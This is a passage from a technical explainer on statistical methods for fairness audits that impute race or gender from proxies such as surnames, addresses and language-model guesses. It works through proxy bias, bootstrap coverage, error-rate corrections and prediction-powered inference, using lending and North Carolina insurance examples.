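A language model may also give different answers when asked about the same name twice. The auditor can measure this variation by repeating the question, but it reflects only randomness in how the model generates answers. A model that always classifies Andrea as a woman's name would show no variation, even though it misclassifies the Italian men who have that name.

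## What proxy bias does to the intervals

Refitting the imputation model in every bootstrap draw does not remove proxy bias. In the first version of the two-neighbourhood example, where the lender favours White applicants over their Black neighbours, the weighted estimate is −15.6 points and the true disparity is −22. The auditor's draws contain neighbourhoods and approvals but not race, so all 2,000 estimates have the same bias and scatter around −15.6.

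Write B for the bias. Then, roughly,

estimate = true disparity + B + chance error

bootstrap draw = estimate + new chance error

The bootstrap measures how far the draws spread around the estimate. The draws and the estimate both include B, so it cancels out. The usual bootstrap bias correction fails to remove B for the same reason. It subtracts the difference between the average draw and the estimate, which is close to zero here, so it removes only small-sample bias.

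### How fast coverage falls

If the estimates follow a bell curve, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval depends only on b, the size of the bias divided by the standard error:

coverage = Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Bias / standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 2% |

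A bias of half a standard error does little harm, but with a bias of two standard errors, the interval misses the true disparity 52% of the time, nearly always on the same side. If the audited model has no true disparity, the audit would falsely report one at that same rate.

In the example the bias is 6.4 points, whatever the size of the file, while the standard error shrinks as the auditor adds applicants.

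| Applicants | Standard error (points) | Bias / standard error | Coverage, probabilities known | Coverage, 200 labelled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 79% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 11.6 | 0% | 2% |

The last column is for an auditor who estimates the Black shares from 100 labelled people in each neighbourhood and allows for the resulting uncertainty, as the dual bootstrap does. Her intervals are wider, so they contain the true value a little more often, but they are still centred on −15.6.

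### Three sources of bias

The bias in this example comes from the gap between groups that remains among people with the same proxies. It is 0.64 times that gap, so a 10-point gap produces a bias of 6.4 points and a 1-point gap produces a bias of 0.64 points.

An imputation sample that does not resemble the audited population is another source of bias. Take the version of the lender that approves 52% of Eastside applicants and 78% of Westside applicants, regardless of race. Suppose 80% of Eastside's residents are Black, as the imputation sample shows, but only 70% of the lender's Eastside applicants are. The true disparity is then −13.1 points, while the weighted estimate stays at −15.6. A larger imputation sample would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

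BISG is prone to this problem because it applies census data on residents to the applicants that auditors study. McCartan and colleagues add that the census undercounts some minority groups, contains deliberate noise to protect privacy and starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. They suggest replacing the national racial shares in the formula with those of the study population, if the analyst knows them. Suppose Black people apply to a lender half as often as White people with the same names and addresses. An applicant to whom BISG gives odds of 2 to 1 of being Black then has true odds of 1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.67. The adjustment works if names and addresses are distributed within each race of applicants as they are in the census. This assumption fails if, for example, the lender attracts mainly wealthier Black applicants.

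Some mismatches matter little. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) tested two versions of the census's privacy noise on North Carolina voters. The method assigned 15.1% of voters to the wrong group with the 2010 census data, and 15.6% and 15.1% with the two noisy versions. Moving a model between states can matter more. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* trained a model on full names from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina. The model improved predictions less for Hispanic voters in Florida, who are a larger share of voters there than in the training states.

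Assigning each person to a single group also causes bias. *ℓBISG* derives the effect within one area, assuming that names are unrelated to the output among people of the same race there:

estimated gap = true gap × (1 − share of people labelled Black who are White − share of people labelled White who are Black)

If these shares are 20% and 10%, the auditor finds 70% of the true gap. But when she pools many areas, differences between the areas can outweigh this shrinkage, as they do for the thresholded estimate in the two-neighbourhood example.

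### Insurance premiums in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues provide the data to separate these two effects. Among their 1.85 million North Carolina voters, the average car insurance premium was $2.655 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters, based on self-reported race. When the researchers instead assigned each voter to the group with the highest BIFSG probability, the gap was $3.421 a month.

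To see what mixing alone would do, they gave every voter the average premium of their reported race and then compared the groups by imputed race. The gap fell to $1.712. The same figure follows from their counts of correct and incorrect labels:

| Reported race | Average premium relative to White voters | People labelled Black | People labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +$2.655 | 280,480 | 140,072 |
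| White | $0 | 82,036 | 1,126,267 |
| Hispanic | +$3.546 | 3,983 | 12,409 |
| Asian | +$2.041 | 1,836 | 6,533 |
| Other | +$2.533 | 11,346 | 22,671 |
| **Average or total** | | **379,681** | **1,307,952** |

Weighting the premiums by the counts gives an average of $2.084 for people labelled Black and $0.372 for people labelled White, a difference of $1.712. Mixing therefore makes the measured gap $0.943 smaller than the true one. But the regression on imputed race gave $3.421, so something else added $1.709.

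BIFSG infers race partly from address, so White voters labelled Black tend to live in areas with many Black residents, and Black voters labelled White tend to live in mostly White areas. If premiums are higher in areas with many Black residents, both errors widen the estimated gap.

The reported accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. BIFSG correctly labelled only 64.7% of Black voters (280,480 of 433,825). It labelled 140,072 Black voters as White and 82,036 White voters as Black, although the paper describes these errors as comparatively balanced. Balance is a condition in the paper's proof that mislabelling shrinks differences between groups. The $1.712 figure does not depend on balance, because it uses the actual counts.

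The premiums are quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, averaged by ZIP code, age group and gender. Two people in the same ZIP code, age group and gender therefore have the same premium whatever their race. Real insurers also use credit and driving history, which can differ by race within a ZIP code. This dataset can contain almost none of the racial gap within areas that makes the weighted estimate too small, but it can contain large differences between areas, which make the thresholded estimate too large.

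It also contains much less information than 1.85 million independent observations would, because the premiums come from only 100 ZIP codes and are the same for everyone in a given ZIP code, age group and gender. Resampling individual voters would give a very narrow interval around $3.421, while resampling whole ZIP codes would give a wider one that might even contain $2.655. Xin and colleagues give no standard errors for these gaps, so it is hard to tell how far the 29% overstatement would carry over to other places.

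Control variables did not remove the bias in the gap between Black and White voters. With age and gender held fixed, the gap was $2.550 by reported race and $3.263 by imputed race. Adding controls for each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced these figures to $1.736 and $2.272, so the imputed gap was still about 30% too large. For Asian, Hispanic and other voters, the imputed and reported gaps agreed to within about 5% with controls.

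### Errors that follow neighbourhoods

Xin and colleagues also compared how many people BIFSG labelled Black in each ZIP code with how many reported being Black. On average, BIFSG labelled 541 too few. But for every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above its proportional share, BIFSG labelled about 122 more people Black. (The paper defines the difference as reported minus labelled counts, but the intercepts in its table fit labelled minus reported.) In a ZIP code of average size, BIFSG therefore labels too few people Black when fewer than about 36% of voters are Black and too many when the share is higher, which makes the state look more segregated than it is.

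The error that remained after adjusting for racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment was still correlated with premiums. With only 100 ZIP codes, this correlation is uncertain, particularly for Black voters, but it fits the gap between $1.712 and $3.421.

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) cites work by Argyle and Barber showing that BISG is most likely to misclassify members of racial minorities as White if they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods. A lender's model probably approves such people more often than others of their race. Labelling the Black applicants among them as White therefore lowers the estimated Black approval rate, which exaggerates the disparity.

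Part of this pattern comes from surnames missing from the Census Bureau's table. The 2020 table, published in April 2026, covers 156,620 surnames and about 90% of the population. For everyone else, standard BISG uses only the address. In the voter files of North Carolina and Florida, 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters have surnames missing from the table, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* found that among voters with missing surnames, BISG's predictions were worst in the poorest areas for White voters and in the richest areas for Black and Hispanic voters.

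When the researchers predicted race from these voters' full names, the link with income weakened considerably. They conclude that the missing surnames largely explain the link. However, they tested only the roughly 12% of voters with missing surnames, so the result cannot show why BISG's errors vary with income among the other 88%.

### Comparisons with reported race elsewhere

BISG overstated disparities in some mortgage studies, but according to Xin and colleagues, Voicu's 2018 mortgage study found that it sometimes understated them, depending on how the analyst used the probabilities. Chen and colleagues got both results from one set of mortgage applications by switching from the thresholded to the weighted estimator.

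For party registration, both estimators underestimate the gap. Among McCartan and colleagues' North Carolina voters, the true Black–White gap in Democratic registration was 54.6 points, but the thresholded estimate was 32.5 and the weighted estimate was 24.1. This is probably because Black and White neighbours often belong to different parties, whereas in the insurance data they pay the same premium. Mixing the groups therefore removes most of the gap in party registration, and differences between areas do not make up for it. An auditor cannot infer the direction of the error from a study of another outcome, even one in the same state with nearly the same proxies.

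Better estimates for each group do not guarantee a better estimate of the gap between them. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) used BIFSG on health records in which patients' race was often reported late. For every outcome studied, imputing the missing race reduced the average error in estimates of how common the outcome was within groups. But it significantly reduced the error in disparities for only three outcomes: diabetes diagnoses, electrocardiograms and HbA1c blood-sugar tests. The error in a disparity can grow even when the errors for both groups shrink, for instance if those errors previously cancelled out.

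Hard labels make even a simple count of people inaccurate. *ℓBISG* assigned each registered voter in a Florida sample to the most likely group, which overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the voters' group probabilities instead understated it by 1.4 points.

### Better predictions of race

Researchers have recently improved the predictions, but it is less clear how much this improves disparity estimates. For North Carolina voters whose surnames are missing from the census table, the full-name model described above cut the average error in the Black share of census tracts from 10.0 to 5.3 percentage points. For all voters, the error fell only from 7.9 to 7.5 points, because most surnames are in the table and the method does not change the predictions for those.

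The 2020 census tables are the first to include first names, and they list 53,616. Analysts using BIFSG previously had to take first names from other sources, such as the voter files of a few states. First names can also reduce the bias in disparity estimates. *ℓBISG* replaces the surname table with lists of typical names for each group, then applies McCartan and colleagues' method to estimate the share of each group registered as Democrats. For Black voters, adding first names cut the average bias across counties from 2.3 to 0.8 percentage points in Florida and from 2.6 to 1.4 in North Carolina.

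Language models can be more accurate than BISG on some tests. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gave models the names and counties of 10,000 voters per state, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. In North Carolina, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified 80.0% of the Black voters, compared with 65.2% for a version of BISG that uses first and middle names. But it correctly identified 84.4% of the White voters, compared with 92.9% for that version of BISG.

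That trade could hurt an audit, because White voters are far more numerous in reality. At the same rates, about 64,000 more Black voters in the insurance study would be labelled correctly, and about 105,000 more White voters would be labelled incorrectly. Some of those White voters would be labelled Hispanic or Asian, so the net effect on the gap between Black and White voters is uncertain. Accuracy on a balanced sample is a poor guide to that effect.

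The errors can also change with a model's settings. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample White and classified 33% of the voters correctly. With reasoning switched off, it classified 73% correctly. An auditor who changed this setting between two audits might report a change in the disparity even though the audited system had not changed.

### When bias outweighs variance

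McCartan and colleagues argue that in large samples, the bias from even small violations of an estimator's assumptions outweighs sampling uncertainty. In their data, the weighted estimate of the gap in party registration was off by 30.5 points. With a million voters, the estimate's standard error is at most about 0.12 points, and even with 20 voters it would be smaller than the bias.

Party registration is an extreme case, since it differs so much between neighbours of different races. For other audits, a useful figure is the sample size at which the bias equals the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size,

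break-even size = n × (standard error with n people / bias)²

At this size coverage is 83%, and with four times as many people it is 48%. In the two-neighbourhood example, with the probabilities known or taken as given, the break-even sizes are:

| Estimate | Bias (points) | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 21.3 | 51 |
| Weighted, 10-point gap between neighbours | 6.4 | 74 |
| Weighted, Eastside's Black share 10 points too high | 2.5 | 500 |
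| Thresholded | 4.0 | 530 |
| Weighted, 1-point gap between neighbours | 0.64 | 7,400 |

Many lenders have more than 7,400 applicants, so even a 1-point gap between neighbours can make an ordinary interval unreliable. In the first version of the example, the thresholded estimate has a higher break-even size than the weighted one, but only because two of its errors partly cancel.

The claim is weaker when few people are labelled. Suppose neighbours differ by 1 point and the auditor knows the race of only 100 people in each neighbourhood. Error in the imputation model then keeps the standard error at 1.47 points or more, over twice the bias, however many applicants she has. With 200,000 applicants, a dual-bootstrap interval, which resamples both datasets, would contain the true disparity about 93% of the time, compared with about 12% for an interval that leaves out imputation uncertainty. When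 neighbours differ by 10 points, resampling both datasets solves almost none of the problem.

Variance also makes up more of the error in small groups, so the same bias reduces coverage less. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and approves about 60% of each group. For a group that makes up 12% of applicants, the approval rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a bias of 4 points reduces coverage to 19%. For a group that makes up 0.6%, the standard error is about 6.3 points, and the same bias leaves coverage at 90%.

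The bias is unlikely to be the same for both groups, though, because proxies identify some groups much better than others. In the 2021 study of census privacy noise, the method missed 29% of Black voters, 30% of Hispanic voters and 36% of Asian voters in North Carolina, but 75% of those in the "other" category. McCartan and colleagues also found large errors in party registration for "other" voters with both the weighted and thresholded estimators, but fairly small errors for Native American voters, who are also a small group. A group's size is therefore a guide to how wide its interval should be, but not to how far off-centre the interval is.

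## Bootstraps that reproduce labelling errors

An ordinary bootstrap leaves proxy bias in place because its draws contain the same labelling errors as the original data. An auditor who knows how often her classifier mislabels people can add more errors of the same kind. If the added errors shrink the estimated disparity by 2 points, the original errors probably shrank it by about as much, so she can move her interval 2 points the other way.

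She needs only two error rates, which she can measure on an outside test set that contains each person's true group and the classifier's label but no outputs. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) develops the method for such data and gives the example of economists who guessed charitable donors' ethnicity from their names. The economists checked their classifier on North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported ethnicity but not donations.

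The method is for labels that put each person in one group. It can correct the thresholded estimator or a regression on assigned race, but not the weighted estimator.

### How rare errors bias a regression

Write F+ for the share of all records in which the classifier labels a White person Black (a false positive), and F− for the share in which it labels a Black person White (a false negative). If the errors are unrelated to the output among people of the same race, the measured gap is again (1 − s) times the true gap, with

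s = F+ / (share labelled Black) + F− / (share labelled White)

Here s adds up the shares of the two labelled groups that do not belong there. According to Christensen and colleagues, Battaglia, Christensen, Hansen and Sacher showed in 2025 that error rates below 1% can bias a regression substantially and make its usual confidence intervals invalid. They also proposed an analytic correction. In a regression without control variables, it adds back s times the measured gap:

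corrected gap = measured gap × (1 + s)

Small error rates distort estimates most when the group is small. Christensen and colleagues apply the correction to 16,315 job adverts from hotels and restaurants in San Diego. A language model labelled 2.4% of these adverts as remote. In an earlier check of 1,000 adverts, 0.9% were false positives, and the researchers assumed the same rate of false negatives. This gives s = 0.009/0.024 + 0.009/0.976 = 0.38, mostly because more than a third of the jobs labelled remote may not be remote. The correction raised the estimated gap in log wages between remote and other jobs from 0.649 to 0.897.

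An auditor could apply the same formula to the language model that guesses gender from first names, where 10% of the people with each label had the wrong one. The measured gap was −10 points and s is 0.2, so the formula gives a corrected gap of −12 points. Dividing by 1 − s gives the exact answer, −12.5. The weighted estimator gave −8 from the same data because it assumes that men and women with the same label have the same approval rate. The error-rate correction instead assumes that the lender approves mislabelled women as often as other women, and likewise for men. That assumption seems more plausible if the lender's model doesn't use first names.

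Control variables can make the bias worse. If the classifier makes equally many errors in each direction, and those errors are unrelated to the controls, s is the error rate divided by the variance in group membership that the controls do not explain. In the two-neighbourhood example, that variance is 0.25 without controls and 0.16 after controlling for neighbourhood. A name classifier with errors of 0.56% in each direction would shrink the gap by 2.2% without the control and by 3.5% with it.

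*Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates* (Christensen and Hansen, 2026) describes corrections that do not need extensive validation data and provides a Python package, ValidMLInference. An R package on CRAN includes a multiplicative correction that requires an outside estimate of the false-positive rate.

### The small-error framework

Rare errors matter only if the bias they cause is large compared with the standard error. Christensen and colleagues measure this with

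κ = F × √n_P

where F is either error rate and n_P is the size of the audit sample. Their proofs let the error rate fall as the sample grows, so that κ settles at a fixed number. If the error rate stayed the same, the bias would eventually swamp the standard error, and if it fell faster, the bias would become negligible. Holding κ fixed keeps both in the theory. It is a mathematical device, and it doesn't mean that an auditor's classifier improves when she collects more records.

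The test set can be much smaller than the audit sample. If the test set has m people and the audit sample has n_P, the proofs require n_P / m² to approach zero, so a test set of 1,000 can be paired with an audit sample of tens of thousands. The auditor needs only the two error rates and m, which a vendor could publish without releasing the individual test records.

### Four ways to redraw the labels

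Christensen and colleagues compare four bootstraps that all start from the regression on the original labels. For each person, the auditor invents a new output by taking the regression's prediction and adding that person's residual (the actual output minus the predicted output) multiplied by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. She then refits the regression to the invented outputs. She needs a "true" group for each person to invent the output, and a label to refit the regression. The four bootstraps differ in how she chooses the group and the label.

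If she does not resample the labels, she uses the original label for both. The bootstrap data then contain no labelling errors, so the refitted estimates centre on the original estimate and the interval does not shift.

In the fixed-label bootstrap, she treats the original label as the truth when she simulates the output, but refits the regression with a corrupted copy. She changes a Black label to White with probability F− / (share labelled Black), and a White label to Black with probability F+ / (share labelled White). This reproduces both error rates, but it can assign the errors to the wrong people. Suppose the regression controls for income, and Black applicants earn less on average. The added false positives all come from people originally labelled White, so they have higher incomes on average than the added false negatives. The theory assumes that real errors have no such link to income.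 The added errors therefore distort the regression differently from the real ones, and a larger file doesn't fix this. The method is valid if group membership is unrelated to the other covariates.

The coupled-label bootstrap avoids this by drawing the "true" group and the label together. Suppose both error rates are 0.56% and the classifier labels half of the people Black. The auditor then draws each person's pair with these probabilities:

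| New "true" group and new label | Originally labelled Black | Originally labelled White |
|---|---|---|
| Black, labelled Black | 98.3% | 0.56% |
| Black, labelled White | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| White, labelled Black | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| White, labelled White | 0.56% | 98.3% |

Everyone has the same chance of becoming a false positive, and the same chance of becoming a false negative, whatever their original label, so the errors are spread evenly across incomes. The small chance of changing group and label together keeps the expected share labelled Black at 50%.

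The last version adds two adjustments to the coupled-label bootstrap. The variance adjustment allows for uncertainty in the error rates. Before making each bootstrap file, the auditor draws a new number of false positives from a binomial distribution with m trials and probability F+, and divides it by m to get a new rate. She does the same for false negatives. The error rates then vary between bootstrap files about as much as they would between test sets.

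The rotation adjusts for changes in the mix of labels by rescaling each bootstrap result to the original mix. In a robustness check on the San Diego adverts, the researchers doubled the assumed false-negative rate to 1.8%, which barely changed the analytic estimate. But in the coupled-label bootstrap, the added errors cut the expected share of jobs labelled remote from 2.4% to 1.5%. False positives then made up 60% of that group, and the corrected estimate rose from 0.896 to 1.047. The rotation brought it back to 0.905.

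To get the interval, the auditor subtracts the original estimate from each refitted one, finds the range that holds the middle 95% of these differences, and subtracts the two ends of that range from the original estimate. Suppose the original estimate is a gap of 10 points and the middle 95% of the refitted estimates runs from 6 to 10. The differences then run from −4 to 0, so the interval is 10 to 14. Using the middle 95% of the refitted estimates directly, as in the dual bootstrap, would give 6 to 10 and shift the interval in the wrong direction.

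### How well the intervals cover the truth

Christensen and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions of a simulation, with 499 bootstrap draws in each. They created files in which a covariate affected the output twice as strongly in one group as in the other. The target was the difference between the two slopes, whose true value was 1. In the smallest files, with 8,000 records and a test set of 707 people, the nominal 95% intervals had this coverage:

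| Method | Equal groups, 0.56% errors | Equal groups, 1.1% | Equal groups, 1.7% | 5% group, 0.56% errors | 5% group, 1.1% | 5% group, 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label resampling | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed-label | 73.2% | 69.5% | 70.8% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Coupled-label | 85.1% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 82.6% | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Coupled-label, both adjustments | 94.5% | 94.6% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 90.4% | 79.4% |
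| Analytic correction | 93.8% | 93.8% | 92.3% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 84.6% |

Each error rate is the share of all records mislabelled in each direction, so "0.56%" means the classifier mislabels about 1.1% of people in total. The error rates correspond to κ of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

With equal groups and the lowest error rate, the uncorrected estimate was about 0.04 too low, roughly three standard errors, which explains the 15.5% coverage. The fixed-label bootstrap overcorrected by about 0.01. The coupled-label bootstrap centred the interval nearly correctly but made it too narrow, because it treated the error rates as exact. At these rates, a test set of 707 people contains on average four false positives and four false negatives, so another test set could easily contain two or six of either. Allowing for this variation widened the typical interval from 0.06 to 0.08 and raised coverage to 94.5%.

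The adjustments were still needed with larger files. With 32,000 records, a test set of 1,414 and κ still at 0.5, coverage was 64.9% for the fixed-label bootstrap, 80.6% for the coupled-label bootstrap and 94.2% with both adjustments.

When the group makes up only 5% of the sample, the fixed-label bootstrap does about as well as the coupled-label one. Group membership in this design is almost unrelated to the covariate, so it matters little which people are mislabelled. The harder problem is that the correction becomes inaccurate, because it adds back s times the measured gap, which is already too small, instead of s times the true gap. The corrected gap is therefore (1 − s) × (1 + s) = 1 − s² of the true one. In the simulation, the uncorrected estimates for the 5% group were too low by 0.08, 0.16 and 0.25 at the three error rates. After the adjusted bootstrap, they were still too low by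 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07, close to the squares of the uncorrected errors.

These results fit Christensen and colleagues' recommendation to use the coupled-label bootstrap with both adjustments over the other bootstraps in all situations. But at the highest error rate for the 5% group, the analytic correction had better coverage (84.6% compared with 79.4%), partly because its intervals were wider.

The benefit would be smaller in many audits, because the simulated output had little random noise. Suppose a lender has 8,000 applicants in two equal groups and approves 60% of one and 70% of the other. Random labelling errors of 0.56% in each direction shrink the 10-point gap by only 0.22 points. The gap's standard error is 1.06 points, so an ordinary interval would be nearly correct. The bias would equal the standard error at about 180,000 applicants.

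### Race proxies make too many errors

These methods assume that labelling errors are rare, but race proxies make many. Among the North Carolina voters whom Xin and colleagues studied, false positives for Black voters were 5.4% of all records and false negatives were 8.3%. In a sample of 8,000, κ would be 4.8 for false positives and 7.4 for false negatives, compared with at most 1.5 in the simulations. For all 1.85 million voters, it would be about 73 and 113. An auditor would have to cut the sample to about 330 voters to bring κ for false negatives down to 1.5.

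Restricting the data to Black and White voters whom BIFSG labelled Black or White gives a rough idea of the consequences. White voters make up 22.6% of those labelled Black, and Black voters 11.1% of those labelled White, so s, the sum of these shares, is 0.337. Even if these errors were random, the corrected gap would be about 11% too small, because s² is 0.11.

The auditor could avoid this shortfall by dividing the measured gap by 1 − s. She could also repeat the bootstrap, each time simulating outputs from the latest corrected estimate. With random errors, the estimate would rise from 66% of the true gap to 89%, then 96%, then 99%. However, Christensen and colleagues' proofs do not cover intervals made this way, or error rates that stay at 5% to 8% as the file grows.

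Survival analysis has a similar problem. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) corrects a regression for the time until an event, such as death, using accuracy figures that a vendor reports. The method uses a straight line to relate the true covariate to the extracted one, which according to the paper works least well for covariates with only a few possible values. For a yes-or-no covariate, the line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. A more flexible correction would avoid this but would need more detailed figures from the vendor.

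### When the errors are linked to the output

The rarity of errors is not the only condition. The bootstraps also assume that errors are almost unrelated to the part of the output that the regression cannot explain. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an exact formula for the measured gap when this fails. For Black and White applicants, it is

measured gap = (1 − s) × true gap + k1 × d1 + k0 × d0

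Here d1 is the average output of correctly labelled Black applicants minus that of Black applicants labelled White, and d0 is the average output of White applicants labelled Black minus that of correctly labelled White applicants. The weights k1 and k0 depend only on the error rates and the group sizes, and are never negative.

In the first version of the two-neighbourhood example, the thresholded estimator labels everyone in Eastside Black and everyone in Westside White. A fifth of each labelled group is wrong, so s is 0.4, and both weights are 0.32. The lender approves applicants of either race 20 points less often in Eastside than in Westside, so d1 and d0 are both −20 points. The formula then gives

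0.6 × (−22) + 0.32 × (−20) + 0.32 × (−20) = −13.2 − 6.4 − 6.4 = −26

which is the thresholded estimate. A bootstrap that reproduces the error rates accounts only for the shrinkage from −22 to −13.2. It would move the estimate from −26 to −36.4, further from the truth. Dividing by 0.6 would give −43.3, the same as the regression estimate. The two agree because regressing the output on the probability of being Black given the label is the same as dividing the labelled gap by 1 − s. Both methods therefore need the proxies to have no link to the output once race is known.

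The same problem is larger in the insurance data. The gap in monthly premiums between Black and White voters was $2.655 by reported race and $3.421 by imputed race. Adding back 33.7% would raise the imputed gap to about $4.57, and dividing by 1 − s would raise it to about $5.16. The correction would increase the overstatement from 29% to at least 72%, and a dual adjustment for uncertainty in the error rates would not reduce it.

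In other data, the correction can be too small. Farahat used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. It missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than the ones it caught in similar industries and at similar levels. The model tended to miss adverts that mentioned remote work only once in a long text, and long adverts were usually for better-paid jobs. The regression on the model's labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%, and this pattern caused about two-thirds of that bias.

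### Errors that differ between neighbourhoods

For a regression with controls, Christensen and colleagues also require the effects of false positives and false negatives to offset each other across the covariates. They show this holds in a model without interactions if a well-fitted logistic classifier uses the same covariates as the regression and draws each label at random from its predicted probability. In Eastside, such a classifier would label 80% of applicants Black at random, whatever their true race. It would mislabel 16% of Eastside's applicants as Black and 16% as White, so the errors would balance.

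Auditors who assign each person to the most likely group do not get this balance. In the example, all the false positives are in Eastside and all the false negatives are in Westside. In North Carolina, BIFSG similarly labels too many people Black in ZIP codes with many Black residents and too few elsewhere. Drawing each label at random from the probabilities would restore the balance if the probabilities were correct. But in the example it would also raise the share of mislabelled applicants from 20% to 32%, which makes the small-error theory even less suitable.

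The same condition usually implies equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, which auditors should check rather than assume. Compared with employers' own records, the language model in Farahat's study made about 300 false positives and 2,600 false negatives. A researcher who measured only the false-positive rate and used it for both would have set the false-negative rate almost nine times too low. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to detect remote work, made about 2,700 false positives and 2,500 false negatives on the same adverts.

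### Moving error rates to another population

The outside test set must have the same error rates, F+ and F−, as the audited population. Both are shares of all records, so they change with the group's share of the population. About 23% of the North Carolina voters are Black. BIFSG failed to label 35% of them as Black and wrongly labelled 7% of everyone else as Black. If these rates also held for a lender with 10% Black applicants, false positives would be 6.3% of all records and false negatives 3.5%, compared with 5.4% and 8.3% among the voters. About half of the applicants labelled Black would not be Black.

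Even this adjustment assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for Black voters and Black applicants. BIFSG uses addresses, so its accuracy depends on where each group lives. Farahat considers error-rate corrections the right choice when researchers cannot link true labels to outputs, for example when they have checked a name classifier on a voter roll. A classifier that uses only names avoids some of the dependence on neighbourhood, though names can also correlate with income.

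### What a bootstrap for race proxies would need

Voter records include addresses, so an auditor could estimate separate error rates for neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups, then add errors at the local rate. A proof that this works would have to allow for error rates that remain large in big samples, and for noisy estimates in areas with few voters in the test set.

The method would also require that, among people of the same race in the same area, the labels are unrelated to the output. McCartan and colleagues make a similar assumption about surnames. The labels must also vary within each area, so the method could not help in the two-neighbourhood example, where everyone in an area has the same label.

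The proof would also have to cover more than two groups. Christensen and colleagues say their method extends easily to several labels, but with five racial groups there are 20 kinds of error, and some would be very rare in a test set. Their proofs also assume that records are independent, so for the insurance data an auditor would have to resample whole ZIP codes or give everyone in a ZIP code the same random multiplier.

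Finally, the disparity may differ between areas, for example if a lender treats Black applicants worse in some neighbourhoods than in others. A regression with controls then gives a weighted average of the local gaps. Farahat points out that correcting the regression coefficient for labelling errors recovers that average, which may differ from the disparity the auditor wants to measure.

None of these extensions would reveal whether the errors are linked to the output, because the test set contains no outputs. To estimate d1 and d0, the auditor needs both the true race and the output for some of the same people.

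## Correcting the estimate with a small labelled sample

Suppose the auditor picks 500 of a lender's 10,000 applicants at random and learns their race. She already has their proxies and decisions, so she can calculate the disparity among them twice, once from true race and once from the imputed probabilities. The difference between the two estimates the error from imputation, and she can subtract it from the imputed estimate for everyone else.

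### The corrected estimate

corrected disparity = imputed disparity among unlabelled people + (true disparity among labelled people − imputed disparity among labelled people)

Take the first version of the two-neighbourhood example, in which the true disparity is −22 points and the weighted estimate settles at −15.6. Suppose the 500 labelled applicants turn out like this:

| | Black applicants | Approved | White applicants | Approved | All approved |
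|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 200 | 96 | 50 | 30 | 126 of 250 |
| Westside | 50 | 36 | 200 | 162 | 198 of 250 |

- **True race:** the lender approved 132 of 250 Black applicants (52.8%) and 192 of 250 White applicants (76.8%), a disparity of −24.0 points.
- **Imputed race, same people:** the weighted estimate is 0.6 × (50.4 − 79.2) = −17.3 points.
- **Measured error:** −24.0 − (−17.3) = −6.7 points.

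If the other 9,500 applicants give a weighted estimate of −15.6, the corrected disparity is −15.6 − 6.7 = −22.3 points. The labelled people alone overstated the gap by 2 points, partly because they happened to differ more between neighbourhoods than the rest of the file. The imputed estimates reveal that difference, and the correction removes most of it. (The improvement is usually smaller than in this draw.)

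Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this kind of correction in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Most early papers on it impute outcomes. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), for example, compares error rates between known groups when the true outcome is missing for most people. Its intervals kept their nominal coverage even when the predictions were random numbers.

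In an audit with imputed race, the group is missing and the output is known. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) cover this case in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*. They use the formula above, which they call Predict-Then-Debias and trace to a paper from 2000. Some prediction-powered methods instead correct the loss that a regression minimises. With imputed covariates, the corrected loss can stop being convex, and the usual guarantees then fail.

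### How much the unlabelled people help

The labelled and unlabelled people are independent, so the variance again has two parts:

variance = V / n_U + R / n_L

Here n_U and n_L are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled people. V is the weighted estimator's variance per person, as before, and R is the variance per person of the difference between the true and imputed disparities.

In the example, the true disparity has a variance per person of (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.5 = 0.862. V is 0.303, and the covariance between the true and imputed contributions is 0.293. R is therefore 0.862 + 0.303 − 2 × 0.293 = 0.578 before rounding. The standard error of the corrected disparity is

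√(0.303 / 9,500 + 0.578 / 500) = 0.034

| Method | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone, 10,000 people | 6.4 | 0.55 |
| Labels alone, 500 people | 0 | 4.2 |
| Combination | 0 | 3.4 |

Imputation alone has by far the smallest standard error, but its interval almost never contains the true disparity. Combining imputation with the labelled sample gives an interval of ±6.8 points, compared with ±8.1 points for the labels alone.

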